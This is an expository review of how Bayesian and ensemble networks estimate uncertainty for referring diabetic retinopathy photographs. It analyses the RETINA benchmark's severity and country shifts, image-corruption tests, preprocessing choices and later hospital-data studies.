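Every method used the same ResNet-50 architecture. For each method and task, Band and colleagues tried at least 32 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate, and kept the combination with the highest AUC on validation images from the training source. They then trained six networks with those settings and different random seeds. The results for single networks are averages over these six.

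Each ensemble combines three networks drawn from the same six, and the ensemble results are averages over six such draws, so each network appears in three ensembles on average. Because of this overlap, the ensembles' standard errors, often 0.1 percentage points or less, understate how much the results would vary with newly trained networks.

Each network with random weights or dropout made five passes per image, and total entropy set the order of referral.

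| | Severity Shift | Country Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 33,545 from EyePACS, grades 0–2 | 35,126 from EyePACS, all grades |
| In-domain test images | 40,727 from EyePACS, grades 0–2 | 42,670 from EyePACS, all grades |
| Shifted test images | 3,524 from EyePACS, grades 3–4 | 2,929 from APTOS, all grades |

The sizes imply that the severe test set includes images removed from the training set. The two in-domain test sets differ by 1,943 images, and adding the 1,581 severe images missing from the training data gives exactly 3,524, the size of the severe test set. Some of these patients may have a less severely affected second eye whose image stayed in the training set, which would make the shift slightly smaller than it would be with new patients.

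The code and trained networks are public. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) used both tasks in *Plex* as a hard test of large pretrained models, because retinal photographs look very different from the web images used for pretraining.

### Severity Shift

This task simulates the situation of a developer who has too few advanced cases to train on. Band and colleagues expected a good network to recognise severe disease, since many of its signs are stronger versions of those in moderate disease. They also expected the network to be less certain about severe cases, because some signs appear only in advanced disease.

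Every shifted image shows a diseased eye, so accuracy on these images equals sensitivity, and AUC is undefined because there are no healthy eyes. A network that classified every eye as diseased would have 100% accuracy on the shifted images, and its errors on healthy eyes would show up only in its accuracy on grades 0–2.

| Method | Accuracy, grades 0–2 | Sensitivity, grades 3–4 | With half referred | With 70% referred |
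|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 87.9% | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.5% | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Function-space | 89.5% | 68.6% | 88.5% | 99.6% |
| Mean-field | 87.8% | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Rank-1 | 88.3% | 67.5% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| Radial | 86.7% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 89.3% | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.4% | 87.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

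Dropout started well ahead and made most of the improvement still possible. By these figures, the half it referred contained about 98% of its missed cases, compared with 87% for the deterministic network and 58% for the radial one. The radial results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard error of 10 to 14 percentage points.

Dropout reached 100% sensitivity at a referral rate of about 50%, nearly 20 percentage points lower than the deterministic network's rate. Band and colleagues attribute dropout's success to epistemic uncertainty, which a deterministic network cannot express. In their poster for the benchmark, they state more generally that methods that capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty outperform deterministic networks.

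The table doesn't support the general version of the claim. Function-space, mean-field, rank-1 and radial inference also capture epistemic uncertainty, but with half the images referred, all four had lower sensitivity than the deterministic network, as did the deep ensemble. Some of these gaps are small compared with the deterministic network's standard error of 3.3 points. The paper acknowledges that the other variational methods did worse.

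The comparison also doesn't show that dropout's sampling was responsible for the difference. In 2019 the deterministic and dropout baselines shared the same trained weights, but here they came from separate training runs, and dropout during training may have produced a better network. The deterministic network's probabilities were poor even on images like those in its training set. On grades 0–2, its negative log-likelihood was 1.27, compared with 0.29 for dropout and 0.69 for assigning every image a probability of 0.5.

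Ensembling helped surprisingly little. The deep ensemble recognised 74.5% of severe eyes, compared with 74.4% for a single network. A majority vote of three such networks would recognise 84% if their errors were independent, so the ensemble's members must have missed largely the same eyes. This fits the conjecture that networks trained on milder disease miss the same signs, although networks also share errors on familiar images, where the effect is less harmful.

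Band and colleagues plotted histograms of uncertainty for each grade, separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. The deterministic, rank-1 and mean-field networks gave low uncertainty to many of their errors on grades 3 and 4. These errors are dangerous because a patient who should see an ophthalmologist within three months would get a confident all-clear.

Dropout's 99.5% sensitivity also depends on referring half of the severe images. In a clinic, those images would be mixed with other patients' images, and dropout was usually more certain about severe eyes than about ordinary ones. Entropy detected severe images with an AUROC of only 0.349, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold that referred half of the ordinary images would probably refer fewer than half of the severe ones, and sensitivity among the severe eyes left to the software would then be between 86.4% and 99.5%.

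### Country Shift

Before any referral, the shift from EyePACS to the Indian APTOS dataset did not appear to hurt performance. Every method had a higher AUC on APTOS than on EyePACS. The AUC rose from 0.914 to 0.940 for dropout and from 0.833 to 0.914 for mean-field inference. Only the dropout networks could reach both 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on EyePACS, while essentially every method could on APTOS.

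Referring 70% of the images to an expert raised dropout's AUC to 0.974 on EyePACS but lowered it to 0.653 on APTOS.

| Method | APTOS AUC: none → half → 70% referred | APTOS accuracy: none → half → 70% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.922 → 0.801 → 0.554 | 86.2% → 87.6% → 85.4% |
| Mean-field | 0.914 → 0.938 → 0.930 | 84.1% → 92.1% → 92.7% |
| Radial | 0.907 → 0.820 → 0.664 | 71.8% → 81.5% → 85.9% |
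| Function-space | 0.941 → 0.906 → 0.772 | 87.6% → 90.7% → 89.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.940 → 0.874 → 0.653 | 86.8% → 88.1% → 88.2% |
| Rank-1 | 0.925 → 0.901 → 0.751 | 86.2% → 91.4% → 89.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.942 → 0.912 → 0.674 | 87.5% → 92.4% → 90.1% |
| Ensemble, mean-field | 0.932 → 0.949 → 0.942 | 87.0% → 93.7% → 94.0% |
| Ensemble, radial | 0.918 → 0.786 → 0.609 | 69.0% → 79.8% → 86.7% |
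| Ensemble, function-space | 0.946 → 0.907 → 0.741 | 88.9% → 91.1% → 89.8% |
| Ensemble, dropout | 0.941 → 0.868 → 0.623 | 87.6% → 88.0% → 87.7% |
| Ensemble, rank-1 | 0.941 → 0.949 → 0.924 | 88.3% → 93.5% → 93.8% |

Only the mean-field network, its ensemble and the rank-1 ensemble kept an AUC above 0.9 throughout. The accuracy results were less bad. With 70% of photographs referred to an expert, eleven of the twelve methods were at least slightly more accurate on the rest than with no referral, and the twelfth, the deterministic network, lost less than a point. Dropout, though, gained only 1.4 points.

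The success of mean-field inference is hard to reconcile with the theory of random first-layer weights, which predicts that noisy images hurt networks with such weights most. APTOS images are noisier than EyePACS images, yet the mean-field network's AUC rose by 0.081 between the two datasets, three times as much as dropout's. Either retinal photographs have few of the constant patches that the theory requires, or the changes Band and colleagues made to the training objective kept the randomness of the weights small.

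### Was referral no better than random?

Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods the uncertainty estimates on APTOS were "no better than random referral". Measured by AUC, they were worse, because random referral leaves AUC flat, whereas AUC fell as these methods referred more images. But AUC on the retained images can fall even while referral is removing errors, and in this benchmark that happened without any shift. On the in-domain images of the Severity Shift task, referring half of them lowered AUC for nine of the twelve methods. The rank-1 ensemble's AUC fell from 0.851 to 0.756, while its accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.1%.

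The errors themselves give a better test. The reported accuracies imply the following error rates for images at different levels of uncertainty:

| Method and test images | Most uncertain half | Next 20% | Most certain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, EyePACS | 18.7% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Deterministic, APTOS | 15.2% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| Dropout, EyePACS | 15.6% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Dropout, APTOS | 14.5% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
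| Mean-field ensemble, EyePACS | 19.8% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Mean-field ensemble, APTOS | 19.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

On EyePACS, dropout was wrong eight times as often on the half of images it was most uncertain about as on the 30% it was most certain about. On APTOS, the three error rates were nearly equal, so its uncertainty was almost no help in identifying errors. Its confident predictions were about six times as likely to be wrong as on EyePACS, while its error rate on uncertain images was no higher.

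Referring half the images at random would catch 50% of the errors. On APTOS, the dropout ensemble did little better, catching 52%, and the single dropout and deterministic networks each caught 55%. The deep ensemble did much better, catching 70%, as did the mean-field network and its ensemble, which caught 75% and 76%. These results were still below those on EyePACS, where every method except the radial networks caught between 81% and 87%.

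A pooled test set would have hidden most of this. Band and colleagues also scored the methods on EyePACS and APTOS combined, where APTOS supplies about 6% of the images. The dropout ensemble ranked first on this combined set, with an accuracy of 96.4% averaged over all referral rates. When they repeated the APTOS images until both sources had equal weight, its accuracy fell to 92.0%, below the ensembles of every other method except radial inference. A screening network that adds one new clinic and monitors only overall accuracy could similarly miss poor performance at that clinic.

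### More certain abroad than at home

Most methods tended to be more certain about photographs from APTOS, which came from an unfamiliar country, than about those from EyePACS, their training source, although they should have been less certain. Band and colleagues used entropy to distinguish the two sets, and the AUROC ranged from 0.365 for the radial ensemble to 0.524 for the mean-field ensemble. Only the mean-field network and its ensemble exceeded 0.5.

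The drop in uncertainty on APTOS is a problem because it extended to wrong predictions. Lower uncertainty is otherwise acceptable if the images are easier, and the higher AUC on APTOS suggests that in one sense they were. Leibig and colleagues had seen a similar but harmless drop on Messidor.

The three methods with the highest AUROC for detecting APTOS images, the mean-field network and the mean-field and rank-1 ensembles, were also the three whose AUC did not deteriorate with referral. With so few methods, several of them related, this could be coincidence, but it is consistent with the idea that these three avoided a general rise in confidence that affected the others.

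Because uncertainty drops on the Indian photographs, a clinic that keeps the threshold it set on EyePACS would probably refer a smaller share of them than it had planned and leave more of the software's confident errors unreviewed.

### The retained errors were probably false alarms

Accuracy and AUC cannot reveal whether the confident errors on APTOS were healthy eyes called diseased or diseased eyes called healthy. With 70% of the images referred, dropout had an accuracy of 88.2% and an AUC of 0.653. Two opposite situations would produce almost exactly those numbers:

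| Per 100 retained images | Confident false alarms | Confident missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes | 83 | 17 |
| Healthy eyes | 17 | 83 |
| Errors | 12 healthy eyes called diseased | 12 diseased eyes called healthy |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The calculation assumes that scores do not usefully rank eyes within the group a network classifies as diseased or within the group it classifies as healthy. The last row separates the two cases. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Unless the network ranks images well, the area under the precision-recall curve is high when most images are diseased and low when few are.

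Band and colleagues report this area for APTOS only as an average over all referral rates. The average was 0.916 for dropout and 0.923 for the deterministic network, compared with 0.888 and 0.897 with no referral. Averages this high make a fall towards 0.41 unlikely. These summary scores therefore suggest that the images the networks were most certain about were mostly of diseased eyes, with some healthy eyes confidently classed as diseased. The class mix is consistent with this inference, since Band and colleagues put 40.7% of APTOS images in the referable grades, enough to fill the most certain 30% with diseased eyes.

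Negative log-likelihood on the retained images also confirms that the errors were confident, though it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. It should fall as referral removes doubtful cases. For dropout on EyePACS, it fell from 0.29 with no referral to an average of 0.19 over the referral curve, but on APTOS it rose from 1.07 to 1.87. On APTOS it rose for ten of the twelve methods, including mean-field inference, and fell only for the two radial ones. The deterministic network was an extreme case. Its negative log-likelihood of 2.68 on APTOS before referral means that, in a typical error, it gave the correct label a probability of less than one in three million.

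The inference could be checked most directly with the histograms of uncertainty for each grade of APTOS image, which Band and colleagues include in their appendix. If it is right, the confident errors should be concentrated at grades 0 and 1. Band and colleagues discuss only the histograms for Severity Shift, where every error at grades 3 and 4 is by definition a missed case, so we cannot tell from their discussion whether the inference holds for APTOS.

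A confident false alarm wastes an appointment but is much less dangerous than a confident all-clear. However, clinics can't assume that confident errors will be false alarms, because most of the errors left after referral in Mardhani's transfer from APTOS to DDR were missed cases of disease.

### Class mix and labels

The share of referable eyes is twice as high in APTOS as in EyePACS, which might by itself explain the odd curves. To test this, Band and colleagues resampled APTOS to match the mix of grades in EyePACS, drawing 10,000 images, many of them duplicates. The ROC curves improved further. Referral also worked slightly better than on the original APTOS images, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on EyePACS. The order of the methods hardly changed.

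AUC depends on how hard the non-referable eyes are to recognise, though not on their share of the images. Mild retinopathy makes up 17% of the non-referable images in APTOS and 9% in EyePACS, so matching the mix replaced many borderline eyes with clearly healthy ones. This helps explain the further improvement in the ROC curves.

Band and colleagues conclude that something other than the mix of grades must be responsible, such as the equipment or the patients. The control does rule out the mix of grades as the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effects of cameras from those of patients. It also leaves open a third possibility, that Indian and American graders used different thresholds between mild and moderate disease. If APTOS graders recorded as mild what EyePACS graders would have called moderate, a network could be marked wrong for a confident prediction that was correct by the standards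 of its training data.

The Spanish regrading of APTOS moved 9% of the mild images up to moderate. If the same rate held in the benchmark's test set, about 27 images would move. Dropout made about 104 errors on the 30% of images it was most certain about, so even if all 27 were among those errors, about three-quarters would remain. The regrading covers only one kind of label problem, so it doesn't set a firm limit, but mislabelled mild eyes probably don't explain all of the confident errors.

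### Tuning on shifted images

All the results so far come from settings chosen on in-domain images, as they would be if the developer didn't know what shift to expect. A developer who knows where the system will be used could collect some labelled photographs there first. Band and colleagues simulated this with 733 APTOS images, which they kept out of the test set and did not use for training. They repeated these images until there were as many as in the EyePACS validation set, pooled the two, and chose the settings with the highest accuracy averaged over all referral rates.

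The table gives that average accuracy on the APTOS test images, first with settings chosen on EyePACS alone and then with settings chosen on both datasets.

| Method | One network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 87.3% → 88.2% | 91.0% → 90.7% |
| Mean-field | 90.5% → 89.9% | 92.4% → 93.7% |
| Radial | 81.9% → 92.7% | 80.8% → 94.6% |
| Function-space | 90.6% → 92.9% | 90.9% → 94.3% |
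| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.9% → 90.8% | 89.0% → 91.1% |
| Rank-1 | 89.7% → 88.3% | 92.8% → 90.9% |

The radial ensemble went from last place to first, with its average AUC over the curve rising from 0.762 to 0.953. The function-space ensemble's average rose from 0.832 to 0.938. Rank-1 networks got worse, and the changes for the deep ensemble and the single mean-field network are within the noise, although Band and colleagues describe the improvement as significant across methods.

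It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the APTOS images, because the new procedure also changed the criterion for selecting settings from AUC to accuracy under referral. When selected by AUC, the radial networks classified only 74.2% of EyePACS images correctly, fewer than if every image had been labelled non-referable. AUC does not depend on where the cut-off is placed, so the selection did not penalise a bad one. With the new procedure, the radial networks' accuracy on EyePACS also rose, to 85.9%, and the APTOS images may have contributed nothing to this improvement. A run that used the new criterion on EyePACS images alone would have separated the two effects.

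For some methods, the improvement came with worse performance on EyePACS, the source of their training data. Averaged over the referral curve, the function-space network's AUC on EyePACS fell from 0.916 to 0.884, and the radial network's fell from 0.879 to 0.820. Dropout's fell only from 0.947 to 0.944.

The same procedure helped on Severity Shift, where the extra validation images showed severe disease. Before referral, the deterministic network's sensitivity to severe disease rose from 74.4% to 81.5% and the function-space network's from 68.6% to 79.8%. Because every added image was diseased, the procedure also favors networks that label more eyes as diseased, whether or not they are. This seems to have happened with mean-field inference, whose sensitivity rose from 71.5% to 79.8% while its accuracy on grades 0–2 fell from 87.8% to 83.7%. The deep ensemble, however, gained nearly nine points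 of sensitivity with no loss of in-domain accuracy, so the benefit of a shifted validation set can go beyond changing the cut-off for calling an eye diseased.

### The clash with the 2019 results

Filos and colleagues had trained on the same source and tested on the same Indian photographs, from APTOS, but found that referral helped every method and helped mean-field inference the least of the Bayesian methods. The table compares the effect of referring half the APTOS images in the two studies.

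| Method | Change in AUC, 2019 | Change in AUC, 2021 | Errors caught, 2019 | Errors caught, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | +0.025 | −0.121 | 52% | 55% |
| Mean-field | +0.033 | +0.024 | 59% | 75% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.059 | −0.066 | 63% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | +0.046 | −0.030 | 63% | 70% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | +0.051 | −0.073 | 69% | 52% |

The two studies' AUC results disagree about almost everything, but their results for errors caught are closer. In both studies, the deterministic network was barely better than chance at catching errors, and the deep ensemble was useful. The order of dropout and mean-field inference reversed between the studies.

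Different starting points explain part of the contrast in AUC. Before referral, the small networks of 2019 had an AUC of about 0.75 on APTOS, while the networks of 2021 started above 0.9. The 2019 networks already ranked cases poorly, so their ranking had little room to worsen. Starting points cannot explain the reversal between dropout and mean-field inference, because the two methods started close together in both studies.

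The studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time:

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG variant, about 2.5 million parameters | ResNet-50, about 25 million |
| Training images | About 28,100 | 35,126 |
| Image preparation | Resized to 512 × 512, colours standardised | Retina rescaled, local average colour subtracted, edges clipped |
| Dropout rate | Fixed at 0.2 | Tuned |
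| Passes per image, dropout | 100 | 5 |
| Mean-field network | Fewer channels, to stay within the parameter limit | Full ResNet-50, with a reweighted KL term and a prior tied to the learned means |
| Networks trained per method | 9 | 6 |

Some of these explanations are unlikely. Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the 0.066 fall in dropout's AUC on APTOS in 2021, which had a standard error of about 0.003. Averaging five passes instead of 100 adds noise, but that noise would also worsen the ranking on EyePACS, where dropout caught 86% of its errors.

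The changes to the mean-field network more likely explain its improvement, since Farquhar and colleagues had already found that its results on EyePACS were very sensitive to how it was trained.

The most likely causes of dropout's decline are the larger network and the image preparation. A network with ten times the parameters can fit its training source more closely and become more confident about images that resemble it. Subtracting the local average colour removes some differences between cameras but can amplify artefacts, and Band and colleagues' tests show that changing only the strength of this step can alter a referral curve on APTOS. Training the 2019 network on the 2021 images, and the 2021 network on the 2019 images, would show which change mattered more.

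## Tests with degraded images and changed preprocessing

Country Shift changed the cameras and the patients together, whereas a corruption test changes only the image. Researchers blur or darken test photographs with known grades in increasing steps, and run the same trained network on every version. The correct grade stays the same, so any change in the predictions must come from the degradation. Useful uncertainty estimates should rise as accuracy falls.

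### The original design

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for such tests. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They recorded accuracy and calibration error at each strength and examined how confidence and entropy changed.

With every method, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as distortion increased. Good calibration on clean images did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error grew sharply with stronger distortion.

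Deep ensembles did best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not produce the same gain, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Methods that made only the last layer Bayesian did worse on shifted images than an ordinary network, so the last-layer methods that Mardhani and others now build on frozen retinal models may have the same weakness. Mean-field inference was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet.

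Later researchers mostly changed which corruptions they tested. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied nine kinds to pathology images and found that error rates roughly doubled and confidence became unreliable. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) covers 12 medical datasets and uses corruptions specific to each type of imaging, whereas the generic collections include snow and frost, which don't help predict what goes wrong in an eye clinic.

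### Degraded photographs of the retina

In *Comparing the Robustness of ResNet, Swin-Transformer, and MLP-Mixer under Unique Distribution Shifts*, Ishihara and Matsumoto (2023) simulated three faults of retinal photography on EyePACS images: bad lighting, blur, and spots from dust on the lens. They tested nine networks, none of them Bayesian, on detecting referable disease. The ResNets had AUCs of 0.889 to 0.904 on clean images and lost between 0.025 and 0.083, depending on the fault and the size of the network. Swin-Transformers, which use attention instead of convolution, had higher AUCs on clean images and lost less.

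Calibration did not follow this pattern. Dust raised the ResNets' calibration error from 0.012–0.034 on clean images to 0.043–0.103, while blur sometimes barely changed it. The networks that detected disease best were not consistently the best calibrated.

Performance depends heavily on how much the images are degraded. In *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026), a light blur lowered grading accuracy only from 84.2% to 83.1%. *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, which used 455,491 retinal images, found that AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.900 once compressed files were smaller than 250 KB.

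Training can also reduce the damage. *Look at What Matters* (2026) tested grading on three datasets not used in training and scored it by weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Blur lowered kappa by 0.053 for an ordinarily trained network and by 0.004 for the paper's own method. Without the part of the method that keeps grades consistent between clean and degraded images, the drop was 0.081. Consistency is desirable as long as the lesions remain visible, but if blur has hidden them, the unchanged grade may be wrong.

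None of these retinal studies tests whether a Bayesian network becomes more uncertain as its accuracy falls. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout, ensembles and other methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs, but even it did not score how they respond to image corruption. Theory predicts that noise should hurt networks with random first-layer weights more than deterministic networks. This prediction therefore remains untested on retinal images, although the experiment would be fairly simple.

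### Errors that raised no alarm

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) does track uncertainty under image corruption, using Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes per image. The study adapted the retinal foundation model RETFound to screen for 24 eye diseases. It used RFMiD, a public collection of 3,200 photographs from three cameras. It also trained a small model to combine several measures, including the dropout results, into a predicted risk that the decision was unsafe. "Unsafe" meant that the network misclassified the eye as normal or abnormal, or missed a disease that was present.

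On clean images, 35.8% of decisions were unsafe and the average predicted risk was 0.357. Severe blur raised the unsafe share to 72.0%, but the predicted risk fell to 0.125. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the uncertainty, changed little. The predicted risk also fell at the most severe levels of contrast loss, compression and overexposure, but it rose when the images were darker or part of the retina was missing.

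The likely explanation is that heavy blur removes small lesions and makes a diseased eye look healthy. Every dropout pass then receives the same healthy-looking image, so the predictions vary little. The error counts are consistent with this. Only 20.9% of the test eyes were normal, so false alarms on normal eyes can explain at most 21 of the 72 unsafe decisions per 100 images. In the other 51 or more, the network missed an abnormality or a disease. These errors are more dangerous than the confident errors on APTOS, which were probably false alarms.

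Sulman and colleagues set a threshold on clean images so that about 5% of all images would be both unsafe and accepted without review. Under the worst corruption, this share was 53.1%.

### Too poor to grade, or hard to grade

A clinic cannot tell from predictive entropy whether an eye is borderline or its photograph is badly blurred, and the two cases need different responses. A specialist can give an opinion on a borderline eye in a sharp photograph, and a second photograph would add little. A badly blurred photograph may be too poor for anyone to grade, in which case the patient needs another photograph or a different kind of examination. Predictive entropy also may not be high for the blurred photograph.

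The simplest dedicated quality checks use image statistics to assess a photograph without diagnosing it. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026) measures average brightness to find bad lighting, and the variance of an edge-detecting filter's output to find blur, since a blurred image has few sharp edges. Sulman and colleagues combined nine such statistics into a distance from their validation images. Before the diagnostic network runs, their system refers any photograph whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile.

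This check reduced the worst rate of accepted unsafe decisions from 53.1% to 28.0%. The remaining problem was severe loss of contrast, which the statistics only partly detected. The same check reduced the worst rate from 60.2% to 7.7% when used in front of a less accurate version of RETFound, so the check's value depends on how the diagnostic network handles the images that get through.

On clean images, adding the quality statistics raised the error-detection AUROC by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant. A quality check can therefore supplement predictive uncertainty but not replace it. The check takes 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 199 for the 20 dropout passes.

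Neural networks can also judge image quality, but their agreement with experts varies. *The German National Cohort* compared four networks with the average ratings of five experts on 100 images and found rank correlations of 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.54.

Clinics should not simply discard poor-quality images, because doing so would remove many of the patients who most need to be seen. *CalibCause* (2026) cites data in which the share of referable eyes rose as image quality fell, from 17.4% to 27.8% in one dataset and from 28.6% to 81.9% in DDR. One possible reason is that advanced disease can itself degrade the image, as when blood leaks into the gel in front of the retina.

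### The RETINA preprocessing experiment

Developers also alter photographs deliberately, before the network sees them. Band and colleagues tested how much one such choice affected their benchmark. Their preparation, taken from the winner of the Kaggle competition, has three steps:

1. Rescale the photograph so that the retina has a radius of 300 pixels.
2. Blur a copy of the image to get the average colour around each pixel, and subtract it from the original.
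3. Clip the image to 90% of its size to remove effects at the edge.

A number called the blur constant controls the second step. The width of the blur, measured as a standard deviation, is

σ = 300 / blur constant

so constants of 5, 10, 20 and 30 give widths of 60, 30, 15 and 10 pixels. At 30, the benchmark's default, the average follows the image closely, and subtracting it removes everything but fine detail. At 5, broader patterns survive, and so does more of the noise.

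Band and colleagues tested the four constants with four methods. Each cell in the table gives the AUC on APTOS when 70% of the images are referred, then the share of errors caught when half are referred, which is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Method | Constant 5 | Constant 10 | Constant 20 | Constant 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.553, 64% | 0.511, 59% | 0.600, 59% | 0.554, 55% |
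| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.625, 64% | 0.596, 63% | 0.638, 54% | 0.653, 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.632, 74% | 0.511, 63% | 0.822, 75% | 0.674, 70% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.632, 62% | 0.596, 61% | 0.583, 47% | 0.623, 52% |

Changing the constant from 30 to 20 raised the deep ensemble's AUC by 0.148, more than its 0.120 lead over the deterministic network at the default setting. The ensemble tied for last place at a constant of 10 but ranked first by a wide margin at 20. A paper that used only one of these two settings could have concluded that ensembles were among the worst methods or the best, depending on the setting. The AUC of 0.674 has a standard error of 0.056, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

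The results varied less when measured by the share of errors caught, with the deep ensemble best, or tied for best, at every constant. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from computing AUC on a small retained set. Some of it does not, since the dropout ensemble caught 62% of its errors at a constant of 5 but only 47% at 20, which is slightly worse than random referral.

A developer without Indian photographs would have had no reason to choose 20, because 30 gave the deep ensemble a higher AUC on EyePACS.

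On severe disease, lower constants appeared to help dropout:

| Constant | Dropout, sensitivity on grades 3–4 | Dropout, accuracy on grades 0–2 | Deterministic, sensitivity on grades 3–4 | Deterministic, accuracy on grades 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.5% | 76.1% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 84.2% | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| 20 | 87.2% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 87.3% |
| 30 | 86.4% | 90.5% | 74.4% | 87.9% |

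The gain in sensitivity from 86.4% to 93.5% is much less attractive given the increase in false positives reflected in the second column. About 46 of every 1,000 EyePACS test images show severe or proliferative disease. A constant of 5 would find roughly three more of them but wrongly flag about 137 more of the other 954 images. The network was probably calling more eyes diseased in general.

Here the choice of method affected sensitivity more than the preprocessing did. Dropout's sensitivity was 12 to 23 percentage points higher than the deterministic network's at every constant, and dropout's own sensitivity varied by only 7 points across the constants.

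Band and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the networks for each constant. If they did not, the lower settings were a kind of corruption, and some of the accuracy lost on EyePACS would come from the mismatch with the training images.

### Real changes of camera and population

A corruption test can show that blur causes errors and how much blur it takes, but it cannot replace testing at a new clinic. For instance, adding synthetic blur degrades images of healthy and diseased eyes equally, whereas in the data that *CalibCause* cites, poor image quality and disease tend to occur together.

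Some studies use naturally poor images instead. In *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, AUC was 0.918 for eyes with an artificial lens and 0.833 for eyes with their natural lens, which can be cloudy. That difference is more than twice the effect of heavy compression, but people who have had lens surgery may differ from other patients in other ways. In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare performance across the quality labels supplied with two Brazilian datasets, one of which contains images taken with a phone camera. They caution that the phone dataset also has different patients and a different mix of labels, so a poor result on it cannot be attributed to the phone alone.

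Sulman and colleagues tested one system both on corrupted RFMiD images and, without retraining, on ODIR-5K, which has different patients and cameras. On ODIR-5K, the AUC for telling normal from abnormal eyes fell from 0.974 to 0.663, partly because the new labels were unreliable. Mutual information again changed little, from 0.0292 to 0.0271. However, the predicted risk, which had dropped under severe blur, rose from 0.357 to 0.489, and the system referred 87.4% of the images. Greater caution was appropriate, but the system was poor at identifying which images it got wrong. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.558, compared with 0.766 on RFMiD.

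## Later studies on hospital data, new datasets and pretrained retinal models

In the RETINA benchmark, AUC fell sharply on APTOS for networks trained from scratch on a single source, EyePACS. Later studies changed the training data, the test data and the networks. Referral usually failed again on APTOS, but it worked on French photographs and, when the task had only two classes, on photographs from a Finnish hospital. Uncertainty estimates can therefore still be useful after a change of country.

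### A Finnish hospital dataset

*Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) uses 56,419 photographs from the routine work of the Central Finland Health Care District. Only 10% of the test images show referable disease, about half the EyePACS share, and 1.8% show severe or proliferative disease.

One group of networks was trained on EyePACS and another on the Finnish images. Each group had a deterministic baseline and nine approximate Bayesian methods: a deep ensemble, plus a single network and an ensemble for each of dropout, mean-field variational inference, radial variational inference and generalised variational inference. Generalised variational inference replaces the KL divergence with another divergence that is less sensitive to a badly chosen prior.

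The table gives AUC for referable disease with no referral and with half the images referred by entropy, for networks trained on EyePACS.

| Method | EyePACS | Finnish hospital | Messidor-2 | APTOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.950 → 0.974 | 0.939 → 0.964 | 0.959 → 0.991 | 0.955 → 0.888 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.957 → 0.984 | 0.944 → 0.973 | 0.969 → 0.997 | 0.952 → 0.862 |
| Mean-field | 0.948 → 0.976 | 0.934 → 0.968 | 0.967 → 0.994 | 0.956 → 0.852 |
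| Deep ensemble | 0.958 → 0.979 | 0.944 → 0.980 | 0.968 → 0.996 | 0.953 → 0.889 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.957 → 0.977 | 0.932 → 0.951 | 0.963 → 0.994 | 0.956 → 0.906 |

All ten methods improved with referral on the first three datasets and got worse on APTOS. Mean-field inference lost 0.104 there, although it had gained 0.024 in RETINA. Its earlier gain probably depended on how Band and colleagues trained it. The deterministic network lost the least of the single networks. Jaskari and colleagues attribute its good uncertainty estimates to strong regularisation.

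All ten networks trained on the Finnish images also got worse with referral on APTOS, but improved with it on Messidor-2. Since two quite different training sets led to the same failure, the cause may lie partly in APTOS, for example in its labels or image artefacts. However, the study reports only AUC for this task, and AUC can fall even when referral removes errors. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs.

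### Five grades and a risk-based measure

Jaskari and colleagues also trained networks to predict all five grades. They scored these with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the correct grade:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Cᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ is the number of images that the network puts in grade i and the graders put in grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each grade occurs.

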